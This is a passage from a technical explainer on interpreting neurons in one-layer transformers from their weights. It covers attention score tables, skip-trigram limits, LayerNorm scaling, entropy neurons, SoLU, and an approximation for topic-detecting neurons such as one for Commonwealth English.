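The term with two embeddings depends only on a pair of tokens. Computing it for all pairs gives the table W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, in which the row for "in" would show how strongly "in" attends to every token that might precede it. For gelu-1l, this table has 2.3 billion entries per head, or about 19 billion for the eight heads. But the neurons share these tables, so an analyst only has to understand each head's attention once for all 2,048 neurons.

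Softmax ignores a constant added to all the scores at one position, so only differences within a row affect the attention pattern. A score of 5 may therefore mean strong attention in the row for "in" but weak attention in the row for "at". Elhage and colleagues mention this as an unsolved technical problem, since there is no clearly right way to put different rows on a common scale.

The term with two position embeddings allows a head to attend to a fixed distance, whatever the tokens. Elhage and colleagues found a few such heads in their one-layer models, including one that attends either to the current token or to the one before it. They explain how this can work by assuming that the position embeddings consist of sine waves, or that training makes them so. Take a single pair of coordinates, p_j = (cos ωj, sin ωj), and let W_QK rotate it by the angle ω. Rotating p_j by ω turns it into p_(j+1),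 so the score is

p_i · p_(j+1) = cos(ω(i − j − 1))

This is largest at the previous token, where j = i − 1. A single wave would peak again one period further back, but adding waves of different frequencies leaves only one high peak.

Exponentiating a sum gives a product, so we can also describe an attention weight as a positional factor multiplied by a content factor, divided by the sum of these products over all positions. LayerNorm makes this inexact, because the scale at each position depends on both the token and the position. Gibson still found an approximation that works well for six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, typically misplacing only about 5% of a head's attention. These heads average over long stretches of text, so their effect on a neuron depends more on the general mix of tokens than on any single token.

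Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) apply the same expansion to much larger models in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The residual stream in these models holds more than token embeddings, so they expand the scores over pairs of features found with sparse autoencoders. In one example, a prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". Two pairs of features raise the attention from the last "Mary" to "Sue". One pairs "Mary" with "token after Mary", and the other pairs "name of an aunt or uncle" with itself. They also found a general bias towards attending to names, whatever the current token. Several unrelated pairs can contribute to the same score because each score is a sum over many pairs.

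Because the pair tables are so large, other researchers look for a few directions that explain most of the attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes a method for splitting the space where queries and keys interact into a small number of interpretable parts, and finds parts that correspond to broad categories of meaning in large language models. In a one-layer model, such a method could replace billions of token pairs with a much shorter list.

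### Competition for attention

Even complete query-key tables don't directly show how much a head will attend to each token, because attention to one token leaves less for the others. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limit. It explains the scores, but the analyst has to find by inspection which other positions drew attention away from a given token.

The competition can change which texts make a neuron fire. Suppose W_QK in the small model is the identity matrix. "Q9" then gives itself a score of 2 and gives "the" a score of 0, so 88% of its attention stays on itself. After "the", the pre-activation becomes

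z = −1.5 + 1 + 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.26

The neuron now also fires on "Q9" after "the", although its input direction, bias and both tables are unchanged. In general, when the current token is a base64 fragment, the neuron fires if more than three quarters of the head's attention falls on base64 tokens, including the current one.

A token can also stop a neuron from firing even if the token's score is zero in all the neuron's tables. Suppose we add a fifth token, "def", to the small model, with the embedding (0, 0, 1), and "Q9" attends almost entirely to "def" whenever "def" occurs earlier. The head then contributes almost nothing, so z is about −0.5 and the neuron stays off however much base64 the text contains. A real head could switch off in Python files this way, by attending strongly to Python keywords and copying nothing from them. Someone who sorted the neuron's tables and read only the largest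 entries would miss this effect.

Competition for attention also determines how much repeating a word affects the neuron. Suppose a head can attend only to copies of one word and to the beginning-of-sequence token, which should start every input to Nanda's toy models. If the word scores 10 and the beginning token 0, a single copy of the word gets more than 99.99% of the attention, and further copies add almost nothing. If the word scores 0 and the beginning token 5, one copy gets 0.7% of the attention and ten copies get 6.3%, so the evidence that reaches the neuron grows almost in proportion to the number of copies. The same entry in T_h would help detect whether the word has occurred in the first case, and help count how often it has occurred in the second.

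For a given text, we can run the model, record the attention weights, and use the tables to calculate exactly how much each token contributed to z. Predicting z for new texts from the model's weights is harder, because we also have to predict how the model will divide attention among all the tokens in each text.

### Rules that attention can express alone

Whether a model needs a neuron for a task depends on what the heads can do without it. A head's effect on the logit of a next token c, when the current token t attends to an earlier token s, is

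A(i, j) · v_c(s), where v(s) = W_U W_OV e_s

This is the skip-trigram "s … t, so c" from the 2021 framework, and such rules can encode specific knowledge. Elhage and colleagues found a head that predicts "nes" when the text contains "Israel" and the current token is "K", as part of "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Other heads complete names that the tokenizer has split. "Ralph" is a single token after a space, but at the start of a paragraph it becomes "R" and "alph". At "R", such a head attends back to an earlier "Ralph" and predicts "alph". *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) extends such descriptions to deeper models by writing rules over features instead of tokens. Each rule raises or lowers the likelihood of an output feature.

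Since a head has to attend from t to s for the rule to apply, a skip-trigram already requires two tokens to be present. But a head that attends to the same earlier token can't favour different next words after different current tokens, which is the cause of the errors with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". There the head changes the gap between the logits of "mind" and "bay" by

A(i, j) · (v_mind(keep) − v_bay(keep))

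The attention weight is always positive, so this change has the same sign after "in" as after "at".

The rest of the model can partly correct this. The direct path from the current token to the logits, W_U W_E, can favour "mind" after every "in" and "bay" after every "at". This does little harm when both words are so unlikely elsewhere that raising their logits somewhat makes no difference, but it does more when the words are common. A second head could also attend to "keep" only when the current token is "at" and promote "bay", but a model has far fewer heads than such phrases. Elhage and colleagues often saw these errors in the expanded weights of their models' heads. They expected the model to benefit overall despite the errors, but did not measure how much harm the errors did.

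### What the threshold adds

A neuron's effect on the logit of c is also a product, σ(z) · u_c. The list u is fixed, so a single neuron's output is less flexible than that of a head, which can promote different words depending on where it attends. The neuron has an advantage on the input side, because z adds up evidence from the current token and everything the heads attend to, and the activation function then applies its threshold to the total.

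Suppose a neuron that promotes "bay" has a bias of −1.5, a score of 1 for "at" as the current token, and a score of 2 for "keep" through a head that puts half its attention there. All other scores are zero. After "keep … at", z is −1.5 + 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. After "keep … in", or after "at" without "keep", z is −0.5. With ReLU, the neuron therefore promotes "bay" only after "keep … at". A second neuron can promote "mind" after "keep … in" in the same way.

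Without the threshold, z in the small model would go straight to the logits. Replacing "the" with "Zx" as the previous token would then raise z by 1 and change the logits by the same amount whether the current token was "Q9" or "cat". With ReLU, the previous token matters only when the current token is "Q9" or "Zx". The threshold also lets the neuron respond to combinations of more than two tokens. Suppose "Q9" follows two other tokens and the head divides its attention equally among all three. If both earlier tokens are "Zx", z is 0.5. If "the" replaces one of them, z is −0.17 and the neuron stays off. A skip-trigram includes only one earlier token along with the current one, so it can't require both.

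It would be wrong to conclude that attention can't combine earlier tokens at all. Imagine a language with only four texts, "ACQT", "ADQF", "BCQF" and "BDQT", in which a model must predict the last letter. Knowing one of the first two letters leaves the chances at 50%, so the model has to combine them. Now suppose that each letter simply adds a fixed amount to the logit of T minus the logit of F. The model needs

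A + C > 0, B + D > 0, A + D < 0 and B + C < 0

Adding the two positive sums gives A + B + C + D > 0, but adding the two negative ones gives A + B + C + D < 0, so no set of independent skip-trigrams can solve the task. An attention layer with two heads can, because tokens compete for attention. One head attends to B whenever B is present and copies nothing from it. When B is absent, the head attends to C or D and promotes T for C and F for D. The other head does the same with A in place of B and with T and F swapped.

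A single neuron with a threshold couldn't solve this task either, but two could. One would fire on A with C and the other on B with D. Both would promote T, and the logit bias would favour F when neither fired. Neurons and attention can thus solve some of the same problems in different ways. For a fixed sentence template, an attention-only model with one layer and two heads can even learn to predict the name of whichever of two people is receiving something from the other. In informal tests, word pairs and skip-trigrams described trained one-layer language models fairly well, but not excellently.

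### Choosing a behaviour that needs a neuron

Nanda's advice to avoid behaviour that word pairs or skip-trigrams can produce follows from this. The direct path can predict "Obama" after "Barack", and a single head can help complete "Knesset", so training is less likely to form a neuron for either task. A neuron might still contribute, but its share would be hard to interpret. The loss depends only on the combined prediction, which the direct path, the heads and the neurons can produce in many different proportions, so a component may have a small weight because another already produces the same effect.

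*A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives a more promising example, a family of neurons that distinguish the token "die" in English, German and Dutch text. In English, "die" is usually a verb, while in German and Dutch it is often an article or a pronoun. T_0 can indicate that the current token is "die" but not which language the text is in. The head tables can add evidence about the language, for instance through high scores for common German words, and the threshold can be high enough that the neuron fires only when both the token and the language match. Even here, attention could do part of this without the neuron, because a head at "die" could attend to earlier German words and promote German nouns directly.

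To find text that the neurons help predict, Nanda suggests comparing a model that has neurons with attn-only-1l, the one-layer model in the same family that has no MLP, and looking for tokens that the model with neurons predicts much better. He recommends treating any log-probability below −6, a probability of about 1 in 400, as if it were −6. Otherwise, a token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred thousand would look like a large improvement, even though both models give it a tiny probability. He also advises starting with Python code, which has a more regular structure than ordinary language.

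Comparing attn-only-1l with gelu-1l can narrow the search, but it doesn't identify a neuron. The two models learned separately, so the heads of attn-only-1l may compute what gelu-1l computes in its MLP, and gelu-1l's gain on a token may come from hundreds of neurons. Nanda's list of open problems also includes the question of whether a one-layer model with an MLP fixes the skip-trigram errors of one without, and if so, how. To answer that for "keep … at bay", an analyst would look for neurons that promote "bay" over "mind", then check whether their tables show high scores for "at" as the current token and for "keep" through a head that attends to it.

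## How do the normalisation layers limit these two readings?

Both readings held every LayerNorm scale at its value on one text. A one-layer transformer has three LayerNorms, placed before the attention heads, before the MLP and before the unembedding. Each divides its input by a scale that it recalculates at every position. We can compute the first scale in advance for every token and position. The second depends on what the heads have copied, and the third depends on the whole residual stream, including the output of the neuron under study.

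### What we can merge into the weights

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation r, multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned bias β:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / r(x) + β

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Only the division by r is non-linear. For a neuron, merging the rest into the weights gives

w_in · LN(x) + b = (w_in ⊙ γ) · (x − mean(x)) / r(x) + (b + w_in · β)

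The first bracket on the right is the neuron's effective input direction, and the last is its effective bias. The unembedding works the same way, with W_U β becoming a constant for each token. Subtracting the mean removes the direction of the residual stream in which all entries are equal, so only 511 of gelu-1l's 512 dimensions matter. We can remove that direction permanently by centring every vector the model writes to the stream.

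TransformerLens's HookedTransformer class does this merging by default when it loads a model, as its documentation explains in *further comments*. Anyone who loads the raw weights has to do it by hand, or the tables will be wrong. Suppose a gain of (0.5, 2, 1) came before the neuron in the small model. The neuron's raw input direction, (1, 1, 0), gives "Zx" and "Q9" the same score, but the effective direction, (0.5, 2, 0), gives "Q9" four times the score of "Zx".

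### The scale before attention

The heads read x_0, which contains only a token's embedding and its position embedding, so the scale r_att is a fixed number for each pair of token and position. GPT-2 Small, with 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, has about 51 million such pairs, and we could tabulate the scale for every one. We correct a head's table by dividing each entry by the scale for that token and position. We correct an attention score by dividing it by two scales, one for the attending position and one for the position it attends to.

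The correction is small but worth making. Gibson found that in GPT-2 Small the length of x_0 varies by about 20% either way between tokens at the same position. If a token's x_0 is 20% longer than average, normalisation cuts the token's contribution through a head by a sixth. The length changes only slowly with position, because the position embeddings are nearly perpendicular to the token embeddings and vary little in length, so one scale per token works well across neighbouring positions.

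The current-token table T_0 does not need this correction, because LayerNorm rescales only the copy of the embedding that the heads read. The embedding itself stays in the residual stream at its original length.

### The scale before the MLP

The neuron reads x_mid, whose scale r_mlp depends on everything the heads have added. Leaving position embeddings aside as before, we get

z = b + [c + T_0(t) + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) · T_h(s) / r_att(s, j)] / r_mlp

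The constant c comes from the heads' internal biases. We earlier counted it as part of b, but LayerNorm rescales c along with the rest of the residual stream and does not rescale b.

This changes how much evidence it takes for the neuron to fire. In the small model, when "Q9" follows "Zx", the evidence adds up to 2 and the bias is −1.5, so z is 0.5. If the scale doubles from 1 to 2, the evidence shrinks to 1 and z becomes −0.5. The neuron fires only if the evidence before scaling exceeds 1.5 times the scale. It therefore fires on a base64 fragment after "the" if the scale is below 0.67, but doesn't fire even on two fragments in a row if the scale is above 1.33.

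So a token that scores zero in a neuron's tables can still switch that neuron off, even without competing for attention. Suppose a head copies in a vector that is as long as the rest of the stream and orthogonal to both the rest of the stream and w_in. The vector adds no evidence, but it raises the scale by a factor of √2, so z in the example falls from 0.5 to −0.09.

How much r_mlp varies in practice matters a lot here, but there is little direct evidence about it. Gibson treats it as a function of only the current token and its position, arguing that it varies little once those two are fixed. This seems reasonable for the heads Gibson studied, which average over long stretches of text. It is riskier for a head that puts nearly all its attention on one token, because the vector it copies can differ greatly from one text to the next.

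### The final scale

Doubling the final scale halves every entry in the neuron's list of logit effects. In the small model, an activation of 0.5 then raises the logit of "Zx" by 0.75 instead of 1.5, and its probability from 0.25 to 0.41 instead of 0.55. We can easily correct for this if we know the scale on a given text, but the neuron also changes the scale, which is harder to correct for.

Let x be the centred final residual stream, r its scale and ℓ = W_U x / r the logits, without the constant from the folded bias. The scale is the length of x divided by √d. Differentiating ℓ with respect to the activation gives, for a small change Δa,

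Δℓ ≈ Δa · (u / r − κ · ℓ), where κ = (w_out · x) / |x|²

The first term is the direct logit effect, divided by the current scale. The second is the neuron's effect through the scale. It shrinks all the logits by κ, the proportion by which the stream lengthens per unit of activation. If w_out points partly against x, κ is negative, so the stream shortens and the logits spread out.

The two terms can cancel. If the rest of the stream already points exactly along w_out, the neuron only makes it longer, and LayerNorm removes the extra length. The logits then stay the same whatever the activation, even though the list u gives a large increase for "Zx". *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer et al., 2025) explains that LayerNorm projects the stream onto a sphere, so a small movement along the stream's own direction has no effect.

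For larger changes we need the exact ratio of the new scale to the old:

r_new / r = √(1 + 2κ · Δa + (Δa)² · |w_out|² / |x|²)

The last term matters when w_out is perpendicular to x. The first-order formula then gives no effect through the scale, but a contribution half the length of the stream raises the scale by 12%, and one of equal length raises it by 41%.

Most neurons change the scale very little. Two random directions in 511 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so a neuron that contributes a twentieth of the stream's length changes the scale by well under 1%. The TransformerLens documentation similarly says that one can mostly treat the scale as constant unless the component makes up a good fraction of the stream's length.

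The outputs of attention heads seem to be large enough for the error to matter. For each head in GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues compared the fixed-scale estimate with the exact result of subtracting the head's output and recalculating the LayerNorm. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average effect (confidence interval 30% to 66%). They measured only the logit of the correct token, so part of the error may be a shift common to all logits, which doesn't change the softmax output. They did not measure single neurons, whose outputs are usually much smaller than a whole head's.

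### Neurons that act through the scale

Some neurons affect the predictions despite having almost no direct logit effect, because they write long vectors in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* named them entropy neurons, after entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had the 15th largest weights in the model, yet its effect varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron. When the researchers increased its activation, the final scale rose sharply and the predictions became less certain, while the ranking of the correct token mostly stayed the same.

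This follows from dividing all the logits by a common factor, which can change the model's confidence but not the order of the tokens. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, doubling that factor changes these to 0.75 and 0.25.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether the effect comes through the scale. They picked six entropy neurons from the last layer of GPT-2 Small, chosen for large output weights and little variation in their logit effects, and compared them with 100 random neurons from the same layer. They set each neuron's activation to its mean and measured the change in the model's loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. Then they repeated the ablation with the final scale held at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. The two results differed substantially for the entropy neurons,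 and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The random neurons showed no significant difference.

They also looked for the directions these neurons write to. A singular value decomposition of W_U splits the residual stream into perpendicular directions and gives the factor by which W_U stretches each one. In GPT-2 Small, the factor drops to nearly zero for about the last dozen of 768 directions, and the six neurons write almost entirely to those. Training leaves these directions unused for prediction, which is surprising in a model that has to fit 50,257 tokens into 768 dimensions. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, may contribute. A version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had lower stretch factors than one trained without it, especially among the ten or so smallest.

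Stolfo and colleagues attribute about 80% of these neurons' effect to the normalisation scale in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

The clearest example of how entropy neurons are used is repeated text. The researchers repeated a sequence of 100 tokens so that the model could predict the second half very confidently. When they capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first half, entropy in the second half fell by up to 70%. In naturally occurring repetitions, it fell by at most 20%. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, slightly increasing the model's loss when a confident prediction is right and greatly reducing it when the prediction is wrong.

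However, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* also reports cases in which forcing the entropy neuron's activation up lowered the entropy. The formula for κ suggests one possible reason. The same study found a second neuron that writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.89). If the stream already points in the second neuron's direction, the entropy neuron at first shortens the stream, which makes the model more confident.

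Later work supports the role of the scale. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing each LayerNorm's scale with a constant, one layer at a time. Ablating any of the top three entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium, but ablating them made no difference in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. The researchers doubt that the neurons' lack of effect explains all of the difference in entropy.

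The effect of these neurons on a model's answers is less clear. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then asked them to complete the same sentence. Ablating 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 made it copy the false statement slightly more often. When the model had originally given neither the false answer nor the one it had learned, it switched to copying in 2.5% of cases, against 0.3% when random neurons were ablated. When it had given the learned answer, it switched in only 0.4% of cases, against 0.2%. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, so these neurons don't explain why the two versions of a model differ in confidence.

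Tighidet and colleagues also found that the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than its other neurons, so a search for large weights would miss them. A safer test is to measure the share of w_out's length that lies in directions that W_U maps to nearly zero, which requires only the weights.

None of these studies covers a one-layer model, but gelu-1l has a final LayerNorm, so the same mechanism could operate there. Anyone who finds a gelu-1l neuron with a flat list of logit effects should run this test before calling the neuron unimportant.

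### SoLU and its extra LayerNorm

SoLU, the activation function of solu-1l, multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax share among all the neurons at that position:

a_k = z_k · exp(z_k) / Σ_m exp(z_m)

A neuron with a high pre-activation therefore suppresses the others. Elhage and colleagues chose this function to make the model less likely to spread a feature over many neurons. With four neurons, pre-activations of (4, 0, 0, 0) stay almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

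On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after it removed this performance penalty, but the LayerNorm also undoes some of the suppression, because its output doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations and the softmax denominator therefore cancels out. The next table shows this calculation for four neurons, with a gain of 1 and a bias of 0.

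| Pre-activations | After SoLU | After the extra LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (4, 1, 0, 0) | (3.68, 0.05, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.56, −0.59, −0.59) |

SoLU makes the weak pattern in the second row less than a fifth as large as the strong one in the first, but after LayerNorm the two are identical. The second neuron has a pre-activation of 1 in both the second and third rows, but it adds its output direction in one and subtracts about half of it in the other, only because the first neuron's pre-activation differs.

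Elhage and colleagues suspect that models use LayerNorm's rescaling to store two kinds of features. Features aligned with single neurons would dominate when they are present. Features spread thinly over many neurons would have a large effect only when no neuron is strongly active, because LayerNorm then scales them back up.

Their evidence comes partly from a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. One researcher checked whether about a thousand examples fitted this description. Some had been chosen by the neuron's activation before the extra LayerNorm, and others by its activation after it. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm. The researcher knew how each example had been chosen, and the count covers only one neuron, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. The result does fit the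 arithmetic, and the team had the same impression from looking through various other neurons.

### Choosing between solu-1l and gelu-1l

More neurons look interpretable at first glance in SoLU models, so a candidate is easier to find in solu-1l, but it is harder to explain from the weights. On a recorded text, we can read off a neuron's activation after the extra LayerNorm and multiply it by u. But we need the pre-activations of all 2,048 neurons to predict that activation on a new text. Ablation is also ambiguous, because removing a neuron before the extra LayerNorm changes what all the others write, while removing it afterwards does not.

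The gelu-1l model has only the three ordinary LayerNorms, so it is the better choice for deriving a neuron's behaviour from its weights, even if finding a suitable neuron takes longer.

A model without normalisation would be simpler still. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained without LayerNorm. Once the attention pattern is known, each path from input to output in this model is a fixed product of matrices. Researchers could also try the fine-tuning method of Baroni and colleagues on gelu-1l, which has only three LayerNorms to replace. Fine-tuning would alter the other weights, so they would have to check anything they learned about a neuron against the original model.

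## Can a neuron's response to a whole passage be read from the weights?

Some neurons respond to the subject or style of a passage, such as astronomy or British English, more than to any single word. Most of their input comes through attention heads that average over many tokens. A neuron's tables show how much each token would contribute through a head, but not how much attention the token will get. That attention depends on the whole text, because softmax divides by a sum over all positions.

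Gibson found that for some heads this sum varies so little between texts that a fixed number can replace it. The study covers the first layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 heads and 3,072 neurons. These neurons receive the same kind of input as those in a one-layer model.

### Separating position from content

LayerNorm keeps attention weights from splitting exactly into positional and content factors, because the length by which it divides each embedding depends on both the token and its position. Gibson therefore approximates this length differently for each factor. For the content factor, he treats every earlier token as if it were at the current position, which hardly changes the length. For the positional factor, he assumes a token of typical length and keeps only the difference between the earlier position's embedding and the current one's. This difference is small for nearby positions,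 which get most of the attention, so an error in the length has little effect there.

This is the approximation that typically misplaces about 5% of a head's attention, measured on 100 web texts. With s_j for the token at position j, it gives

A_h(i, j) = pos_h(j) · f_h(s_j) / D_h, where D_h = Σ_k pos_h(k) · f_h(s_k)

The positional kernel, pos_h, is the attention pattern that head h would have if all the tokens were identical. The content factor, f_h, is larger for tokens that the head attends to more, regardless of their position. D_h is the denominator. All three also depend on the current token and its position, which we hold fixed for now.

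Gibson's earlier post, *contextual attention heads in the first layer of gpt 2*, sorts the twelve heads by their kernels and content factors.

| Heads | Where they attend | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | Mainly the previous five tokens | Recognising familiar token sequences |
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Broadly, with weights that decay over about 50 tokens | Summarising the context |
| 1, 5 | Earlier copies of the current token | Detecting repetition |
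| 11 | Much like the six context heads | Unclear |

Apart from repeated tokens, nearly all the information the neurons get about tokens more than about seven positions back comes from the six context heads and head 11. These heads add up tokens in a way that depends little on their order. A first-layer neuron that detects a topic or style must therefore rely on which words occur and roughly how recently, and two passages with the same words in a different order will give it similar inputs.

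### Why the denominator hardly changes

The denominator is a weighted average of the content factors in the text. If we treat the earlier tokens as independent draws from one distribution, its variance is

Var(D_h) = Var(f_h) · Σ_k pos_h(k)²

If a head spreads its kernel evenly over m tokens, the sum of squares is 1/m. Suppose a head's content factors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The denominator's standard deviation is then about 7% of its mean if the head averages over 50 tokens, and about 22% if it averages over five. The denominator is therefore most stable for heads with a broad kernel and a weak preference between tokens, and heads 3, 4 and 7 have neither.

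*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) proves a related result for a single attention layer without positions. If the tokens in the prompt are independent draws from a well-behaved distribution, the layer's output approaches a fixed limit as the prompt gets longer. The proof has to handle the rare case of a token with an exceptionally high score separately, because exponentiation can let that token dominate the sum. Head 10 comes close to this case when the current token has occurred before, because it favours duplicates but otherwise attends fairly evenly.

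Words in real text are not independent. A passage about football contains many football words, and a list contains few stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Even if words were independent, the argument would only explain why the denominator is steady within one kind of text, and it could still differ between a novel and a computer program. Gibson therefore measured the denominators on 1,000 web texts, with "the" as the current token, and found that each head's values cluster around a common centre, some more tightly than others. The values for heads 0, 6 and 8 vary the most, because these heads treat stop words differently from other words.

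We can't compute the typical denominator from the weights alone, because it depends on how often each token occurs in ordinary text. A second post on the method, *positional kernels of attention heads*, calls the denominators "macroscopic properties of the surrounding text" and concludes that a fully weights-based analysis is impossible. But the method needs very little text. Gibson runs the model on one calibration text with an average share of stop words and records one denominator for each of the six context heads.

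### One score for each token

The six kernels are similar enough for Gibson to replace them with a single median kernel, pos. With the denominators fixed, everything else that a token contributes through the six heads fits into one score:

C(t) = Σ_h f_h(t) · T_h(t) / (D_h · r_att(t) · r_mlp)

Here T_h is the neuron's table for head h, and the two r's are the LayerNorm scales before attention and before the MLP. Gibson treats both as constants for a given token, because the current token and position are fixed. The context's contribution to the pre-activation is then approximately

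z_context = Σ_j pos(j) · C(s_j)

The score C(t) combines how strongly the heads attend to a token with how much the neuron responds to what they copy from it. A token can score low because the neuron responds little to what the heads copy from it or because the heads hardly attend to it.

Suppose one head gives a content factor of 2 to content words and 1 to stop words. In a calibration text with equal numbers of each, the denominator is 1.5. If the neuron's table, after LayerNorm, has an entry of 6 for "favour", the score of "favour" is 2 · 6 / 1.5 = 8. With a kernel spread evenly over 100 tokens, one occurrence of "favour" adds 0.08 to the pre-activation. The context makes much difference to a neuron like this only if it contains many such words or the scores are very large.

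To find neurons that depend strongly on context, Gibson ranks each neuron's scores by absolute size and keeps the neuron if the 20th largest is above 5. Gibson chose this threshold to leave at least 100 neurons. Using the 20th score instead of the first stops a neuron from qualifying because of one or two odd tokens.

Most of the neurons that pass have an obvious theme. The highest-scoring tokens include "Jupiter", "telescope" and "galaxies" for neuron 508, "Bitcoin", "wallet" and "miners" for neuron 1231, and old-fashioned English such as "hath", "morrow" and "endeav" for neuron 2533.

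The published list probably makes the neurons look more coherent than they are. Gibson had the language model DeepSeek-R1 name each neuron's theme from its top 50 tokens and told it to leave out offensive neurons and those dominated by strange tokens. Some of the names also fit only some of the top tokens. DeepSeek-R1 labelled neuron 1382 as medical symptoms, but its top tokens include "famous", "surprising", "Genius" and "exaggerated" as well as "headache" and "malaria".

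### The neuron for Commonwealth English

Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth from American English. Its highest-scoring tokens include "UK", "favour", "centre", "behaviour" and "whilst", and its lowest-scoring tokens include "color", "center", "defense", "gotten" and "Texas". Fragments such as "recogn" and "emphas" also score high, probably because they come from British spellings. The American "recognize" is a single token and is among the lowest-scoring, while "recognise" seems to be rare enough that the tokenizer splits it after "recogn".

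Gibson compares this to Naive Bayes, a simple method for classifying text. To decide whether a text is British or American, Naive Bayes adds up a score for each word, the logarithm of how much more often the word occurs in British than in American text. "Favour" has a positive score, "color" has a negative one, and "table" has a score near zero. The neuron's low scores are therefore as important as its high ones, since American words keep it from firing.

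Unlike naive Bayes, which becomes more certain as evidence accumulates, the attention heads take an average, so ten British words in 500 tokens have no more effect than one in 50. The average also gives more weight to recent words, which lets the neuron adjust when an American article quotes a British newspaper at length.

Neuron 704 never fired on the calibration text. To find it in the usual way, an analyst would have needed texts that happened to include enough British English. Here the scores for all the British and American words came from the weights, and the calibration text supplied only six denominators.

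### How accurate is the approximation?

To test the approximation, Gibson put "the" at the current position, ran the model and multiplied the combined output of the six heads by the neuron's input weights. This gave the context's true contribution, to compare with z_context. Across 1,000 random web texts, the median correlation between the two was 0.9485 for the selected neurons. The median fraction of variance unexplained (the average squared error divided by the variance of the true values) was 0.1426.

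These two figures suggest that some of the error is systematic. With a correlation of 0.9485, the best straight-line correction would leave about 0.10 of the variance unexplained. The remaining 0.04 or so would then come from predictions that are consistently too high or low, or too spread out or compressed. This calculation is rough because both figures are medians. Gibson reports a small bias for some neurons and has no explanation for it.

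The high correlation supports the treatment of attention, but it is little evidence that the neurons' names are right. The predicted and true values use the same input weights and OV matrices, so they would agree just as well for a neuron with no recognisable theme. In a much smaller test of the names, Gibson took a few neurons and compared a text that should activate each one with a text that shouldn't. The examples are an astronomy text for neuron 508, a religious one for neuron 1710, British English for neuron 300 and code for neuron 1498.

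The approximation is also better for comparing texts than for estimating exact values. In the earlier post, its predictions for neuron 1710 rose and fell with the true values but were off by about 0.5 at individual positions. When a neuron's pre-activation is near zero, an error of that size is enough to make the prediction wrong about whether the neuron is on or off.

### Why it fails on the Bible

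Neuron 1710 fires on religious texts, but the approximation consistently underestimates the context's contribution on the Bible. The Bible has an unusual share of stop words, so denominators taken from an ordinary text are inaccurate for it.

In the "favour" example, if stop words made up 80% of a new text instead of 50%, the denominator would fall from 1.5 to 1.2 and the correct score for "favour" would rise from 8 to 10. Using the calibration text's denominator would therefore underestimate every token's contribution by a fifth.

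In GPT-2 Small, the direction of the error differs between heads. According to the earlier post, the Bible's verse divisions add many newline characters, which lower the denominator of head 6 and raise that of head 8. This could explain the underestimate if head 6, or another head with a lowered denominator, matters more than head 8 for this neuron.

Code causes a similar problem because it produces unusual denominators for heads 6 and 8. Gibson suggests using a program as the calibration text when studying code, or grouping texts by their denominators and using separate values for each group. Either should help, but the analyst must already know what kind of text a neuron responds to in order to compute its scores accurately. If the neuron's purpose is unknown, the analyst could compute the scores with several calibration texts and check whether the top tokens stay the same.

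### Recalculating the denominator for each text

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, describe a method that adapts to each text. They run a model on 1.5 to 2 million tokens and record how much attention each head pays, on average, from a current token t to an earlier token s when both are present. Calling this average W(t, s), they estimate the attention in a text without repeated tokens as

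W(t, s) / Σ_s' W(t, s')

where the sum runs over the tokens in that text. The Bible would thus get its own denominators, and the current token could be something other than "the".

For reading neurons, this method has drawbacks that Gibson's doesn't. It ignores word order, so a word 400 tokens back counts as much as the previous word. It also requires far more text, and Adler and colleagues cover only the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up about two thirds of the text, while Gibson's method scores the whole vocabulary. Many words that reveal a topic, such as "telescope", are probably not among those 1,000.

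They tested how much a model's loss increases when averages replace its attention, but they did not test single neurons. In three Pythia models, substituting the averages in every layer made almost no difference to the loss for roughly the first 100 training steps. The increase in loss then rose sharply, around the time when induction heads form, and kept growing. At the start of training, a head's attention varied by a factor of only about 1.5 between token types, but by the end the factor was more than 20.

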